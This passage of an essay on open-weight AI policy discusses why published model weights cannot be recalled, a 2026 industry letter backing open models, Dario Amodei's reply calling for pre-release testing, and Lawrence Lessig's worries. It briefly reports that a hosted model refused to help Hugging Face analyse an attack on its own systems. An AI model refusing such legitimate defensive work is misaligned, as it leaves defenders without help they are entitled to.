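A developer needs both comparisons. If an identical model is already on thousands of computers, refusing to publish another may achieve almost nothing, even when the total risk is far too high. Someone then has to reduce the risk in other ways, such as improving defences, because no single developer's release decision can. For a model more capable than any public one, the two comparisons give more similar answers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive testing for open models that would surpass the best closed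 ones.

### When users benefit from irrecallability

The inability to recall a model is also a benefit, and for many users it is the main reason to want the weights. A company can raise the price of a hosted model, change how it behaves or withdraw it, and a government can order it switched off. Someone with the weights can keep using the same model whatever its developer or a government later decides.

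Publication removes the developer's option to change its mind, but it lets each user decide when, or whether, to move to a newer model. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 did not have that choice. Commey's model also includes the risks of hosted models, such as all customers losing a service at once or a government taking control of the provider.

The US government wants this protection for itself. According to Commey, a US national-security memorandum told agencies to prevent vendors or adversaries from disabling the AI systems their missions depend on. The memorandum dates from June 2026, the same month the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users.

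The protection has limits. A model gradually falls behind if its developer stops publishing, and *Project Greenhouse* notes that people with only the weights can't rebuild it with a different mix of data or a different design. Most users of very large models still depend on a cloud company that could cut them off. The protection is much more complete for people who run a small model on their own machine.

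Some users could have their own copy of a model without a public release. Commey suggests that hospitals and other critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own systems for emergencies. A developer that gave copies to fifty hospitals would know who had them and might be able to get them back, although it would lose both advantages if one copy leaked. This arrangement would not help a dissident or a small business that no developer had approved. Publishing the weights would prevent a government from taking the model away from its critics, but any way of publishing them would also prevent it from taking the model away from criminals.

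### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 many companies that build and use AI made this case in a public letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the launch of Kimi K3 prompted it. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says customers want to know they won't be locked into one provider or lose what they have built. A later copy lists more than 200 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

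The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Many researchers can look for flaws in an open model, but outsiders may never notice when a closed one fails. They want safeguards based on "real and demonstrated harms".

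That last demand is the weakest part of the letter. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a hosted model, because the provider can respond to it. Once an open model has been shown to cause harm, it is too late to stop the release. The point about defenders is stronger, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports it, since a hosted model refused to help the company analyse the attack on its systems.

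Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he thought open models could be riskier than closed ones, since developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them.

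Amodei wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, meaning that the model might not do what its developers and users intend. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He admits that such tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to take part.

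Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the public dispute suggested, since both oppose a ban and accept that released weights can't be recalled. They disagree mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer probably differs by field. A software company can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw and send out a fix within days, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly. This favours Amodei's position on models that could help with biological weapons and the signatories' position on ordinary cybersecurity.

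Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, while Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open ones and cloud companies rent out those chips. Commey observes that a company may restrict a model too much if it earns money from controlling access, or publish too freely if misuse would harm other people rather than the company.

### Lessig's change of mind

Lawrence Lessig had a less obvious commercial motive for his view. He founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work, and was on the boards of two leading groups that campaign for free software and digital rights. In Transformer's interview *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, from the time of Llama 3 and GPT-4, he compared an open-weight model to "a bomb that you're making available for free", with no sure way to defuse it.

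Lessig rejected the argument that openness will make AI safer because it made software safer. He said that nobody proposed to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear weapons, and that believing in Linux doesn't commit anyone to making every risk public. His comparison assumes that a model is dangerous in the way a bomb is, which supporters of open models deny, and nearly everything people do with a language model is harmless. Lessig himself thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk.

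But he was right to question the comparison with software. A flaw in Linux puts the people who run it at risk, so they have good reason to install the fix. If a model can help with an attack, the people at risk are usually not the ones running it, and the attacker who has the model doesn't want it fixed. Openness may still help researchers understand the danger, but their discovery doesn't protect the victims the way a software update does.

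Lessig still saw a benefit in open AI projects, which he said were the only way people in developing countries would get access to AI. He also said he might stop worrying if chips could shut down dangerous models and users couldn't remove the models' safeguards. At the time, he said, "we don't have any of those things", and this was still true of leading models in late 2026.
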